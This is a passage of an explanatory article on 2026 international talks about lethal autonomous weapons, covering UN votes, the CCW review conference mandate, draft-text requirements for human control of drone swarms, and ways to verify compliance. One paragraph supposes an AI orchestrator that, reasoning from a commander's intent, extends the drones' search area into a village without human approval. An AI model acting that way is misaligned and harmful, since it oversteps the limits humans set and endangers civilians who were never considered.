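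Singapore made the best practical argument against hurrying, which is that a treaty is hardly effective if the states that can build and use these weapons stay out of it. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines offers some evidence for and against this. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did and gave up the weapon. In 2025, several European states near Russia gave notice that they were leaving, partly because Russia was not bound. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure sooner, because armies already rely heavily on drones.

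### The votes and mandates of autumn 2026

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to A News, the ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. All UN members can vote in the committee, and a resolution needs only a majority to pass. The committee's resolutions are not binding, so a government can support such a call without committing itself to any particular rule.

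The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva the next month and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). They did not get consensus.

The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the verb "elaborate". A group of experts will work on the text over two years and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol.

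The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits. It also lists Ukraine, which has tested drones that select their own targets, among the countries that supported or could accept a protocol. A country at war evidently doesn't have to see such rules as a threat to its defence.

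Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as too weak. Still, it goes further than the last one, under which the experts could only formulate "elements of an instrument", because they are now supposed to produce the instrument itself. Its weakness is that a state can take part for two years and then object if it dislikes the result.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

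An understanding between these two powers could matter more than a report that many smaller states support. But Bessent's wording would not require anyone to select or approve any target, because ordering a swarm to take off is also a military decision.

### What the text would ask of a commander

The September report is not legally binding, so a commander would have to follow it only if a government turned it into orders or a treaty. If a commander tells an orchestrator, "Destroy the tanks in this valley," the swarm counts as a lethal autonomous weapon under the report because the drones choose the tanks.

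Under the December draft, someone would first have had to assess whether the attack was lawful and set its limits. A full order might be to attack only tanks, within an area marked on the map, for 20 minutes, with at most ten strikes. The spoken order gives a target type and a rough area but no time limit or maximum number of strikes. The orchestrator could supply these from default settings, but the commander would then need to know them, so the orchestrator should include them when it repeats the order for confirmation.

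The September report appears to leave more room for indirect control. The commander could exercise it by using drones that had passed realistic tests, studying the valley and setting limits before launch, and nobody would need to watch the attack. But the commander would still have to judge that the expected effects were lawful. That judgment is useful only if the orchestrator has interpreted the order correctly, because if it sends the drones to the next valley, the commander has judged a different attack from the one that happens.

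If the drones instead go to the right valley and the tanks drive out of it into a village, an orchestrator that reasons from the commander's intent might extend the search area to follow them. The December draft would have required human intervention for that change, but the September report dropped the requirement, leaving only the general rules. Strikes in the village might well be unlawful, because nobody had considered the people living there, but a specific rule would have been easier for engineers to build into the software and for a court to apply.

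### Whether anyone could check

Human control of drones is harder to verify than the number of missiles in a silo, because inspectors cannot see a drone's software from the outside and it is easy to change after an inspection. Much of human control also consists of procedures, such as an officer checking a recent picture of a road, that leave no trace on the weapon.

The December draft did not provide for inspections. It required each state to have its own mechanisms for investigating incidents, so if an army were suspected of letting its drones choose targets unlawfully, the investigation would mostly be left to that army's own state. The draft also encouraged states to share their practices on legal reviews voluntarily. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the September text should require anyone to share source code or training data.

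Some limits are physical, which makes them easier to check. A drone that explodes on impact can strike only once, so a force that launches 12 of them cannot carry out more than 12 strikes. If their batteries last 20 minutes and they travel at 60 kilometres per hour, none can fly farther than 20 kilometres from the launch site. An outsider could confirm both limits without seeing any code. But a circle with that radius covers more than 1,250 square kilometres, about 50 times the area in which the commander's drones were hunting howitzers, so physical limits alone are far too loose.

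Before using the weapon, a state could deposit a digital fingerprint of its software with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. The state would not have to reveal the program itself until investigators asked for it after a disputed strike and checked it against the fingerprint. A match would show that the state had handed over the version it fingerprinted, but not that the drones had been running that version. Recovered wreckage might show which version they ran if its memory was still readable.

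Voice control could help investigators, because a system that takes spoken orders can also record them. A recording of the commander's words, with the instructions the orchestrator produced from them, would show whether a person had picked particular tanks or left the choice to the drones. The requirements that states removed in September included traceability, which would have given investigators a reason to expect such records.

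The United States and India have both proposed that states exchange information on how they apply the rules. Participation would be voluntary, and governments would choose what to share. The exchanges could still help allies and neutral countries compare procedures, and might reveal which states have none. Russia and Ukraine are unlikely to believe each other's records during the war, so each will probably keep relying on wrecked drones and intercepted conversations for evidence about the other.
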